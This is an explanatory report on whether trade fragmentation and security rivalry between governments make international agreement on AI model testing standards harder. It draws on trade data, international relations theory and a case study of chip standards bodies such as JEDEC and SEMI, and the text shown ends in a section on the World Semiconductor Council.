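# Does economic fragmentation make international agreement on AI safety standards harder?

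## What does economic fragmentation mean, and what kinds of agreement are at stake?

Economic fragmentation is a policy-driven reduction in trade, investment and technology flows between groups of countries. Since the late 2010s the United States, China and many other governments have restricted trade in chips, telecoms equipment and other goods, often on grounds of national security. Since 2023 some of the same governments have also set up bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer networks, and have looked for common testing methods. A model trained in one country can reach users in most others within hours. A government that wants to know whether a foreign model is safe must therefore test it or rely on someone else's test, and relying on another's test requires some form of agreement. Some of the governments that would need to agree are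 restricting trade with each other.

The idea of fragmentation took its current form at the International Monetary Fund, where Aiyar, Chen and colleagues (2023) described a risk of "policy-driven geoeconomic fragmentation" after several decades of growing integration. According to a column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, the motives for such policies include national security, a wish to depend less on other countries, and domestic aims such as jobs. The term does not cover declines in trade caused by changes in technology or tastes.

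### How far fragmentation has gone

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of global trade, keeps a tally of the trade restrictions that governments impose. Import restrictions adopted since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3% of world imports on 30 June 2026, a record (WTO, 2026). Governments adopted 333 new restrictive measures in the first half of 2026, compared with 300 in all of 2025. The tally shows how much trade the restrictions cover but not how much they prevent. It also includes measures with no security motive, so it overstates how much of the restriction is due to rivalry.

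Discrimination between trading partners has also grown. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member must offer every other member the same tariff as its best-treated partner, with exceptions for free-trade agreements and a few other cases. Staiger (2026) reports in *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade* that the share of world trade on those terms fell from 80% in 2024 to around 72% by early 2026. Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, attributes the fall to new tariffs and wider use of preferential agreements. The sharpest break is between the United States and China, with US imports from China falling 29% in 2025.

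So far, fragmentation has changed who trades with whom more than how much the world trades. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* puts the volume of trade in goods and services at 173 for 2026 (2010 = 100), slightly above the 168 that the 2010–24 trend implies. Demand for AI hardware explains much of this, and China has redirected exports to Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Estimates of what a full split would cost come from simulations. Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to* (2026) reports a WTO simulation in which dividing the world into geopolitical blocs leaves global GDP 5.1% below the baseline by 2050. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) simulated a complete separation of East and West and found losses of up to 12% in some regions. Poorer regions lost most because, in the model, firms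 learn new techniques from the inputs they import. When the split covered only electronic equipment, losses were between 0.4% and 1.9%.

### The instruments

Trade-security linkage means making trade decisions depend on security aims, or using trade measures to pursue them. UNCTAD (2026), the United Nations body for trade and development, lists this linkage as one reason global trade rules have become less predictable. The linkage often goes with security framing, which means presenting a commercial or technical matter as a threat to national security that justifies exceptional measures.

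Export controls are the most important instrument for technology. They require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The American controls on advanced chips are the best known. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not send controlled goods and technology to without a licence. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on it since 2019.

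Trade law leaves room for such measures through its security exceptions. The main exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, permits a government to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels may check whether the circumstances exist. But the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

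### Sanctions follow politics more closely than tariffs do

*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2026) examines which instrument governments use when relations worsen. It uses a language model with web search to compile 833,485 political events between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2024 and score each from −10 (most hostile) to +10. The US Commerce Department's addition of 42 Chinese firms to the Entity List in 2024 scored −7, and the resumption of talks between the US and Chinese militaries on incidents at sea scored +4. The paper combines the scores into a yearly measure of how well two countries get on, then compares each pair among 32 large economies with itself over time.

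When relations between two countries worsened by one standard deviation, roughly the change between the United States and China around the 2018 trade war, the probability of sanctions rose by about 1.4 percentage points. That is a large increase against base rates of 2% to 5%, depending on the type of sanction. Tariffs showed no statistically significant response. The paper suggests that WTO rules are the reason, because the most-favoured-nation commitment makes it hard to raise a tariff against one rival alone, whereas governments can impose sanctions at their own discretion. By the paper's rough calculation, sanctions explain about 18% of the trade that pairs of countries lose when relations worsen, and tariffs at most 2.7%. The paper does not divide up the rest, but it points to uncertainty among firms and to public attitudes. Among members of the European Union and NATO, politics had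 a much weaker effect on trade, and the effect was not statistically significant.

The event data stop in 2024, just before the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners. The Yale Budget Lab put the average effective US tariff at 2.5% in January 2025 and 11.2% in late November 2026, and expects 13.9% if the newest duties take effect (reported in 정, *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*, 2026). In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law (McClelland and Wong, *TPC Tariff Tracker*, 2026). The administration turned to other statutes, and in March the WTO judged that most of the year's changes had replaced one legal instrument with another and left tariff barriers much the same (*Global Trade Outlook and Statistics*, 2026).

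These increases weaken Fan and colleagues' explanation more than their finding. If WTO commitments used to keep tariffs out of political disputes, they no longer restrain the United States in that way, and a study that ran through 2026 might well find a link between tariffs and politics. There is some sign of one. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026) estimates that China faced the highest effective US rate among major trading partners, 34.7% in November 2025. But the duties the administration proposed on 25 November 2026, which Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) puts at 15% to 35%, would also fall on the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other economies. The official complaint is excess industrial capacity, not security, according to Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (2026). American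 tariffs have risen against friends and rivals alike, so they are a poor guide to security rivalry, and sanctions and export controls are a better one.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Agreeing on AI safety standards" can mean several things, which require very different amounts of trust from governments. A phone charger illustrates the differences, since engineers in one country may design it, a laboratory in another may test it, and shops in a hundred may sell it.

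**A shared vocabulary and measurement method** requires the least commitment. Engineers everywhere mean the same thing by a volt, and they can agree on how to measure the current that leaks through a charger's casing without agreeing on a particular design. Britain and the United States both use the volt but have different wall sockets. For an AI model, the equivalent would be agreement on what counts as a successful attack in a hacking test, how many attempts the model gets, and how evaluators report uncertainty. It would also cover capability elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance on a test. A model with good tools and ample computing time can pass a test that it fails without them, so evaluators can compare scores only if they report their effort in the same terms.

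**A common technical standard** goes further. It is an agreed written specification of how something is built, measured or tested. The USB-C specification fixes the shape and wiring of the connector, so a charger from one company fits a phone from another, and a separate safety standard limits shock and fire hazards. A standard for model evaluation (a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold) would list the tasks, the software environment, the tools the model may use, the number of runs and the scoring rules. It might also set the score above which a developer must add safeguards. That score is much harder to agree on than the rest because it settles how much risk is acceptable, and governments can differ on that even when they interpret a test result the same way.

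**Joint testing** means that several institutes test the same model, sharing methods and comparing results. When electrical laboratories each measure the same charger and one reading differs from the rest, that laboratory's equipment or procedure is probably at fault. Joint testing of AI models can similarly show whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from how the evaluators elicited its capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025) has run joint tests. These need more day-to-day trust than a written standard does, since participants see one another's methods and need access to the same model, but each government still draws its own conclusions.

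**Mutual recognition**, the most demanding kind of agreement, means that two authorities accept each other's test or inspection results without repeating the work. Under a scheme of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), certification bodies in more than fifty countries accept one another's test reports on electrical products, so a charger that passes in one country does not need the full set of tests again in another. For an AI model, mutual recognition would mean that Japan, for example, accepted a British finding that the model's safeguards hold and allowed it onto the Japanese market on that basis. If the British evaluators had missed a problem, Japanese users would bear part of the harm. The finding would also apply only to the version tested, and developers change models far more often than manufacturers redesign chargers.

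The kinds of agreement are ordered by how much trust they require, but a country can have a later kind without an earlier one. India bases its safety standard for phone adapters on the IEC's, yet it requires makers to use laboratories in India that its standards bureau recognises, so it shares the standard without accepting foreign test results. The reverse also happens. Two governments with different rules can let each other's laboratories test against the importing country's rules, so that an exporter does all the testing at home. Writing a common standard and accepting foreign test results are therefore separate decisions, and a security dispute could affect one without affecting the other.

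WTO law also treats the two decisions differently. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to use international standards as a basis for their product rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Members have a weaker duty to accept foreign test results. They must do so "whenever possible", and only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. National security is among the aims that can justify a country's own product rules. The agreement covers goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers AI models used over the internet.

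### Who writes standards, and who tests

Most international standards come from bodies that no single government controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member body per country. China's is a government agency, and the American one is a private non-profit. Experts from companies, universities and ministries draft the text in committees. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Industry groups also write standards, often faster. For example, a consortium of electronics companies wrote the USB-C specification, and the IEC adopted it afterwards. Governments mostly get involved at the end, when they make a voluntary standard mandatory by law, as the European Union did by requiring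 USB-C ports on new phones from the end of 2024.

ISO and IEC have a joint committee dedicated to AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but does not specify how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Conformity assessment is separate from standard-setting. It means testing, inspecting or certifying that a product meets a standard, and depending on the product, it may be done by the maker, an independent laboratory or a public authority. A company that sells phone chargers in the European Union may generally test them itself and declare that they comply. Where the law requires an outside laboratory, buyers and regulators need some reason to trust its reports. Accreditation provides one, because it is a formal finding that a laboratory or inspector is competent to do a given kind of test. National accreditation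 bodies assess laboratories against another common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers matters such as instrument calibration and staff training.

The testing of advanced AI models developed largely outside this system. Developers run most of the tests on their own models. Non-profit groups and specialist firms run others, usually by arrangement with the developer, whose permission they need to examine anything an ordinary customer can't see. Government-backed AI safety or security institutes also test models; the most prominent are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes devise test methods, run the tests and advise their governments on the results, jobs that for a phone charger are usually divided among a standards committee, a laboratory and a regulator.

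## Why might security rivalry block technical agreement, and why might it not?

Engineers in rival countries often want standards for the same reason, so that their products work and sell abroad, but their governments may have other priorities. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether governments that distrust each other can cooperate when both would benefit. Most were thinking of arms, alliances and tariffs, but much of their work also applies to standards and laboratory tests.

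### Reasons to expect a block

Academics call security framing securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but argued that speakers make an issue a matter of survival by presenting it as one. They held that speakers can do this with economic or environmental issues as well as military ones, so telecoms equipment can become a security matter without any change in the equipment.

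People who present an issue as a matter of survival also call for an immediate response, according to an overview on the website E-International Relations. Standards committees depend on ordinary procedure, with open membership, slow drafting and votes. A government that invokes an emergency can keep its engineers away from a meeting, or bar a foreign laboratory, without waiting for that procedure. But the theory gives little guidance on how far the emergency will spread. In the 1998 book, security framing succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. A legislature may accept that a foreign company's antennas are dangerous without ever considering the standard for testing antennas.

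The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued that governments should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries. Trade makes both countries richer, and a richer country can spend more on its armed forces, which strengthens the common defence if it is an ally but not if it is a rival. Gowa called this a security externality, because it is a side effect on people outside the transaction. Since a common standard increases trade, the same reasoning should make a government reluctant to share one with an adversary.

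The evidence for this is mixed. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that earlier studies disagreed on whether military alliances affect trade between their members. Fan and colleagues found that politics has little effect on trade inside the European Union and NATO. This fits Gowa's argument, but the EU's single market would produce much the same pattern. The argument is also weaker for testing standards than for trade as a whole, because a method for measuring a model's hacking ability adds little to any country's defence budget. The greater worry is that a test that reliably finds hacking ability could also help a rival train a model to hack.

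Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco argued that a state in this position will turn down a deal that makes it better off if its partner would gain more, since the partner could later use that advantage against it. If V is a state's own payoff and W its partner's, Grieco's formula values the deal at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much weight the state gives to the gap. He held that k is above zero even between allies, and higher between adversaries.

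Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, described a state that expects 25 units from a deal while its partner expects 60. In Grieco's formula, the state subtracts the gap of 35, multiplied by a weight k, from its own gain. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 and the state just accepts it. If k is 0.8, the value falls to −3 and the state refuses. Lieshout meant the example as a criticism, because Grieco argues in words that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, whereas his formula allows some unequal deals. But if the formula is right, a modest rise in hostility can end an agreement that still benefits both sides. In standard-setting, the gap often comes from patents, because when a committee adopts one company's technology, that company's country collects royalties from the rest.

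Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at the networks that carry money and information. These tend to become centralised, because each newcomer gains most by connecting to the hub that everyone else already uses. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others (the panopticon effect) or to cut them off (the chokepoint effect). As Farrell and Newman put it, "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." Their two cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies cut other countries off.

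A government can benefit from controlling a network hub without cutting anyone off. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network gives, and a threat to cut others off can provide that advantage.

This argument applies more to testing than to written standards. A laboratory that certifies products sees confidential designs, and a regulator that stops recognising the laboratory can shut its customers out of a market, at least until they find another laboratory. A published standard gives a government much less leverage, because anyone who has the text can follow it. The main exception is patents, whose owners can demand payment from users or sue them.

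Farrell and Newman expect that governments which fear becoming targets will withdraw from a network or build an alternative. They cite China, which reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. A government might likewise draft its own standard before anyone has excluded it from the common one. But leaving is hard, because a challenger has to persuade many others to move at the same time. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also note that some markets, such as oil, have no central point that a government could seize.

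### Reasons to expect agreement to survive

Many standards solve a coordination problem, in which each side would rather share an answer with the other than have a different one. If two neighbouring countries put broadcasters on the same frequency, neither audience hears anything clearly. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner found that governments reached agreement with little conflict where they only needed to avoid a result that all of them disliked, as in the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s and in international telecommunications before the 1980s. Those decades included the worst years of the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates frequencies.

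When new technologies changed who had power, governments disagreed more about which common arrangement to choose. Krasner described this as a dispute over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Everyone preferred some agreement to none, and bargaining power decided which one they got. Agreement failed altogether where governments disagreed on basic principles and one side was much stronger. This happened in radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), and the strong states did as they liked.

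For AI, agreeing on how to count successful attacks in a hacking test looks like allocating radio frequencies, since nobody gains from incompatible counts. A rule about which political questions a model must refuse to answer would be closer to broadcasting, where governments disagreed about whether information should cross borders freely.

Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Factories that pollute a shared river face this problem, because each one saves money by dumping its waste. An agreement among them needs inspectors, and rivals tend to resist inspection. A coordination standard largely enforces itself, because a company that departs from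 it mostly hurts its own sales.

Developers lose almost nothing by adopting a common definition of a successful attack. But a rule that they must hold back any model scoring above a certain level is expensive to follow, and a developer that breaks it can win customers while its competitors wait. Rivalry should therefore hinder agreement on thresholds more than agreement on methods.

Duncan Snidal reached a compatible result in 1991, in a mathematical reply to the relative-gains argument. He accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals, but showed that it matters much less when the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when more than two states are involved. With two countries, one that refuses an unequal deal at least avoids falling behind, but with thirty, a country that refuses while the rest go ahead falls behind all of them.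 International standards committees usually have dozens of members, which puts them in Snidal's easier case. The development of the most advanced AI models is closer to a contest between two countries, so his reply is less reassuring there.

Lieshout pointed out that Grieco also neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance, and join anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same logic applies to rivals when an accident could harm both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft colliding at sea, while each was still preparing to fight the other. A dangerous AI model could likewise harm people far beyond the country that built it. The shared danger makes agreement easier only if both governments believe in it, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating it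 to slow a competitor down.

Lieshout and Krasner disagree about whether equal power makes cooperation harder. Lieshout argued that states care less about who gains more when they differ greatly in strength, which implies that near-equals should find cooperation hardest. Krasner found agreements where power was fairly balanced, and none in the fields that one side dominated. Krasner's conclusion deserves more weight for technical standards because it comes from actual communications disputes, while Lieshout's comes from a theoretical model. Neither examined laboratories or test results.

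In their history of the internet, Farrell and Newman describe a case where technical coordination survived a serious loss of trust. The US government used to oversee ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. In 2005 and 2012, other governments pressed to move that authority elsewhere. Edward Snowden's leak of American surveillance documents in 2013 made the US position harder to defend, and in 2016 the United States gave up its role. The world still has one domain-name system, but keeping it required the strongest government to give up some control, and the United States had a large commercial interest in keeping the internet open.

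### A small model of the two decisions

Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers on an arbitrary scale shows why rivalry could affect common standards and mutual recognition differently.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to join a common standard. Let m be the share of the market still open to both sides, from 0 to 1, and b the benefit the country would get from the standard if the whole market were open. Let s be the security loss from whatever the country has to disclose, and o the value of using its own standard instead. The country joins if

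m·b − s > o.

For the decision on foreign test results, let t be the testing cost the country saves, p the chance that a foreign laboratory wrongly passes a product, and L the loss that results. The country accepts the results if

m·t − p·L − s > 0.

In the table, b = 10, o = 4, t = 2 and L = 50.

| Decision | Conditions | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Join common standard | m = 1, s = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9, above 4 | Joins |
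| Join common standard | m = 0.7, s = 2 | 7 − 2 = 5, above 4 | Joins |
| Join common standard | m = 0.5, s = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3, below 4 | Uses its own |
| Accept foreign tests | m = 1, s = 0.5, p = 0.01 | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, above 0 | Accepts |
| Accept foreign tests | m = 1, s = 0.5, p = 0.04 | 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, below 0 | Refuses |

The standard remains in place when almost a third of the market is lost and the security cost doubles. Recognition ends even with the market fully open, because the chance of a wrong pass has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25, above the break-even point of 3 in 100.

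The variable p, which measures distrust of a foreign laboratory, appears only in the second condition. A government that thinks the other side's testers are careless or under political pressure can still use the same written method in its own laboratories, but it can't rely on the other side's results. Recognition also offers less, since it saves the cost of a repeat test but exposes the country to a much larger loss. The model therefore predicts that growing distrust will end mutual recognition before it ends common standards.

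Recognition failing before the common standard depends on distrust being the cause. If the market shrinks while everything else stays at its starting value, with s at 1 for the standard and 0.5 for recognition, and p at 0.01, both arrangements fail when m reaches 0.5. The common standard can also fail first. A country with a huge home market and strong patents might value its own standard at 9 instead of 4, and it would then leave the common standard even with m = 1 and s = 1. Recognition could continue, because laboratories can test against another country's rules.

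The values of s are open to question. The model gives recognition a lower security cost because exchanging finished reports usually reveals less than years of drafting standards alongside a rival's engineers. With AI, the reverse may be true because a report on a model's ability to design a pathogen could be more sensitive than anything in a standard. A higher s for recognition would make it fail sooner and strengthen the prediction.

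Shared danger makes a country more willing to adopt a common standard but less willing to rely on foreign testing. If the standard also prevents accidents that would cross borders, its benefit no longer depends entirely on trade. Adding 2 for this benefit to the failing case in the table gives 5 + 2 − 2 = 5, so the country joins. But a more dangerous product also makes a wrong pass more harmful. If L is 150, accepting results from even the reliable laboratory, with p = 0.01, brings no net gain, since 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0. Governments that fear advanced AI might therefore agree on how to test it and still insist on doing the testing themselves.

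The model also assumes that domestic tests are perfect, but domestic laboratories make mistakes too. If a country's own laboratories wrongly pass 2 products in 100 and foreign ones wrongly pass 4, relying on the foreign ones adds a risk of only 2 in 100. The expected loss is 1 and the total is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so accepting the foreign tests makes sense. Governments seldom reason this way in public, because voters are more likely to forgive an error by their own country's inspectors.

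The model is also weak because it treats a country as one decision-maker. Helen Milner's *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* (1992) criticised theories of cooperation for neglecting domestic politics, and the criticism applies here. Experts from companies write much of the text of standards and want the largest possible market, while officials decide whose test results to accept and answer for what goes wrong. Companies may keep working together after their governments have stopped, so common standards are probably more durable than the model implies.

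### How a block would show up

If security rivalry obstructs technical agreement, at least one of these should happen after trade in a product becomes a security matter:

- Delay, meaning that a committee takes longer over a standard than it took over comparable ones before the dispute.
- Lower participation, meaning that fewer companies or countries attend, propose text or vote.
- Exclusion, where a government or a standards body prevents particular organisations from taking part.
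- Rival standards, where two groups of countries use incompatible specifications for the same purpose.
- Withdrawn recognition, where an authority stops accepting test or inspection results that it used to accept.

Security rivalry could disrupt the writing of standards through delay, lower participation, exclusion or rival standards, and it could disrupt the acceptance of test results through withdrawn recognition. Delay is the weakest evidence because committees often run late for ordinary reasons. Participation is easier to count, but attendance can stay high while companies stop offering their best ideas. Exclusion may be only partial, since a ban on one company may still let that country's other engineers take part. Two national documents with different numbers are not rival standards if their technical content is the same. Withdrawn recognition is the easiest to establish because regulators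 publish lists of the laboratories they accept, though a laboratory can also drop off a list because its accreditation lapsed or it closed.

### The limits of case evidence

Semiconductors, telecoms and pharmaceuticals offer two episodes about writing standards (chips and mobile networks) and two about accepting results (telecoms laboratories and drug inspections). That is very little to generalise from. If standards survived rivalry only half the time, both efforts to write them would still survive a quarter of the time by chance. The episodes are also not independent, because the American and Chinese governments are involved in most of them and a single policy change in Washington can affect several industries at once.

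It is also hard to know what would have happened without the rivalry. The pandemic stopped most international travel in 2020, disrupting committee meetings and factory inspections just as the United States was tightening restrictions on Huawei. If two countries don't recognize each other's rules and tests, that doesn't show that rivalry prevented it. Baldwin (2000), in *Regulatory Protectionism, Developing Nations and a Two-Tier World Trade System*, predicted well before the present disputes that mutual recognition would develop mainly among rich countries, and that discrimination against the rest would be greater for advanced products. A change over time between the same two countries is better evidence, especially if they once had mutual recognition and then ended it. Governments' stated reasons are a poor guide to their real ones, because trade law gives them more latitude to act for security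 than to protect domestic firms.

One standard that rivals kept writing together after a security dispute is enough to show that such disputes do not always end cooperation. A few cases can also test the prediction that recognition ends first, since they show the order of events. We can learn less from them about AI, because chips, phones and drugs had established test methods before security disputes began. Evaluators of AI models are still developing theirs, so the United States and China would be starting from distrust, without a habit of cooperation.

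## Did chip export controls stop cooperation on semiconductor standards?

Chip export controls have not stopped cooperation on semiconductor standards. Four years after the United States began cutting China off from advanced chips, American and Chinese companies still belong to the same international standards bodies, which continue to publish standards. But China has built up its own committees, and in one field it has written a national standard even though an international one already existed.

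The chip industry can't show whether distrust ends mutual recognition before it ends common standards, because governments had no large recognition scheme for chips that a dispute could have ended. It provides evidence only about the standards. Manufacturers mostly test their own chips by published methods, and their customers decide whether to believe the results.

### Four years of controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced processors and memory. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses, but these limited the level of chip technology that could be sold to the whole country. That December the department added YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, to the Entity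 List.

China could have turned to Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the other leading makers of chip equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has kept these out of China since 2019. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, and in September the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced of ASML's older machines. Neither government named China as the target.

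In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip export rules. Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the 2022 limit on how fast chips exchange data, so the new rules counted a chip's total processing performance instead. They also covered more countries through which chips might reach China. On 2 December 2024, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the department restricted another 24 types of equipment and three software tools and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Some of the 140 are in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to the official notice from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to AI processors.

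In 2025 the US loosened some chip export controls and tightened others. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some AI models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump then approved sales to China of two reduced-performance AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some members of Congress raised concerns about these sales. But the Commerce Department made it harder to supply foreign-owned chip factories in China. Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) and the Chinese chip subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix lost a status that had let suppliers ship to them without individual licences, according to Global Sanctions' *US amends EARs for foreign-owned semiconductor fabrication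 plants in China* (2025).

In the latest step, BIS (2026) extended its controls to rented computing power, saying that Chinese companies could get round the existing controls by using chips in third countries over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

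China retaliated mainly by restricting purchases and raw material exports. In May 2023 its internet regulator said products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review, as DIGITIMES reported, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. That August, Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. It banned their sale to the United States the day after the American package of December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earth elements, and in November 2025 it suspended the gallium and germanium ban under a truce between the two presidents.

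Neither government aimed these steps at standards. But they could have harmed standards work, because companies feared that explaining a technical proposal to a company on the Entity List might count as an unlicensed export. The Commerce Department first issued guidance on this in August 2019, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 46 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). It later exempted most standards work.

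### JEDEC and memory chips

JEDEC, an industry association near Washington, writes the standards that let one company's memory chip work with another company's processor. Chinese companies were active in it well before the controls. In 2016, at Huawei's proposal, JEDEC set up a task group in China to help Chinese companies take part. About 40 people came to the first meeting in Shenzhen, some of them from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

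Huawei's first break from the semiconductor standards body JEDEC was brief. The company suspended its membership on 17 May 2019, a day after it went on the Entity List, according to a JEDEC statement reported by YugaTech. Android Authority (2019) reported that it was back soon afterwards.

Chinese membership in JEDEC rose after October 2022. JEDEC's *Year in Review* for 2023 counted 69 member companies from mainland China, up from 62 the year before. They made up 19% of the total, and JEDEC expected further growth over the next five years. The rise from 62 to 69 is the best single figure on the effect of the controls, but it covers only their first full year, which was also the year China reopened after the pandemic. By spring 2026 total membership had risen from over 350 companies to over 380, according to JEDEC. That figure has no breakdown by country, so Chinese membership could have fallen.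 Membership also doesn't show how much a company contributes to drafting.

New memory standards have not been consistently delayed either. JEDEC published the third generation of HBM in January 2022, six years after the second, and the fourth in April 2025, a little over three years later. Standards for the low-power memory in phones did slow down. The fifth generation came four and a half years after the fourth, and the sixth, LPDDR6, came more than six years after the fifth, in July 2025. If the controls were slowing committees down, the delay would most likely appear in HBM, because that is the type of memory Washington restricts. Demand for AI hardware probably explains why HBM standards came faster. TechNews' *JEDEC 通過 SPHBM4 標準，為人工智慧時代帶來低成本且具效益解決方案* (2026) reports that JEDEC approved a cheaper variant of HBM in June 2026.

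Chinese companies also use the resulting standards. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) describes one of the first flagship phones to use LPDDR6, with memory from the Chinese company CXMT, little more than a year after JEDEC published the standard. Such early adoption suggests that CXMT does not plan to abandon the common standard.

Trade shows and conferences provide only indirect evidence, since standards aren't written there, and that evidence is mixed. Tsai (2026), in *FMS 2026 opens with major memory makers present*, reported that CXMT was not on the exhibitor list of a memory industry event in California in August 2026, though companies skip trade shows for many reasons. But CXMT and Huawei are both due to present research at a leading chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals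 in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

### SEMI and factory equipment

SEMI is a trade association for companies that supply chip factories. Its standards include specifications for the containers that carry silicon wafers between machines and for how those machines exchange data. SEMI developed 14 new standards in 2025 and has more than 1,110 in all.

SEMI's Chinese committees are still meeting, and foreign companies still attend some of them. SEMI's *Information & Control China TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) lists Intel and the French company Schneider Electric alongside Chinese software and chip companies at a meeting in April 2025. In March 2026, SEMI held a meeting in Shanghai to form a new Chinese committee on environment, health and safety (SEMI, 2026), and in June its Chinese committee on compound semiconductor materials met online. Some of the new proposals from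 China are for solar panels, an industry that China dominates and the chip controls don't cover, so they are weak evidence about the sensitive parts of chipmaking.

Commercial contact outside the committees has also continued, even across the Taiwan Strait. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that mainland companies exhibited materials and chemicals at SEMI's show in Taipei in September 2026. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, has an interest in stressing such contact, but the exhibitors it names did attend.

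The main sign of a split in this field is a parallel Chinese body. In November 2025 China's national committee for chip standards opened a working group on factory equipment and components, with 50 member organisations from the domestic industry, according to *China Establishes IC Equipment Working Group to Drive Industry Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The group's standards could duplicate SEMI's or cover components for which SEMI has nothing suitable.

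### The World Semiconductor Council

The World Semiconductor Council, which grew out of an earlier trade dispute, brings together the chip industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. *第 30回世界半導体会議（WSC）の開催結果について* (2026), by Japan's electronics industry association JEITA, traces the council to the end of a semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan in 1996.

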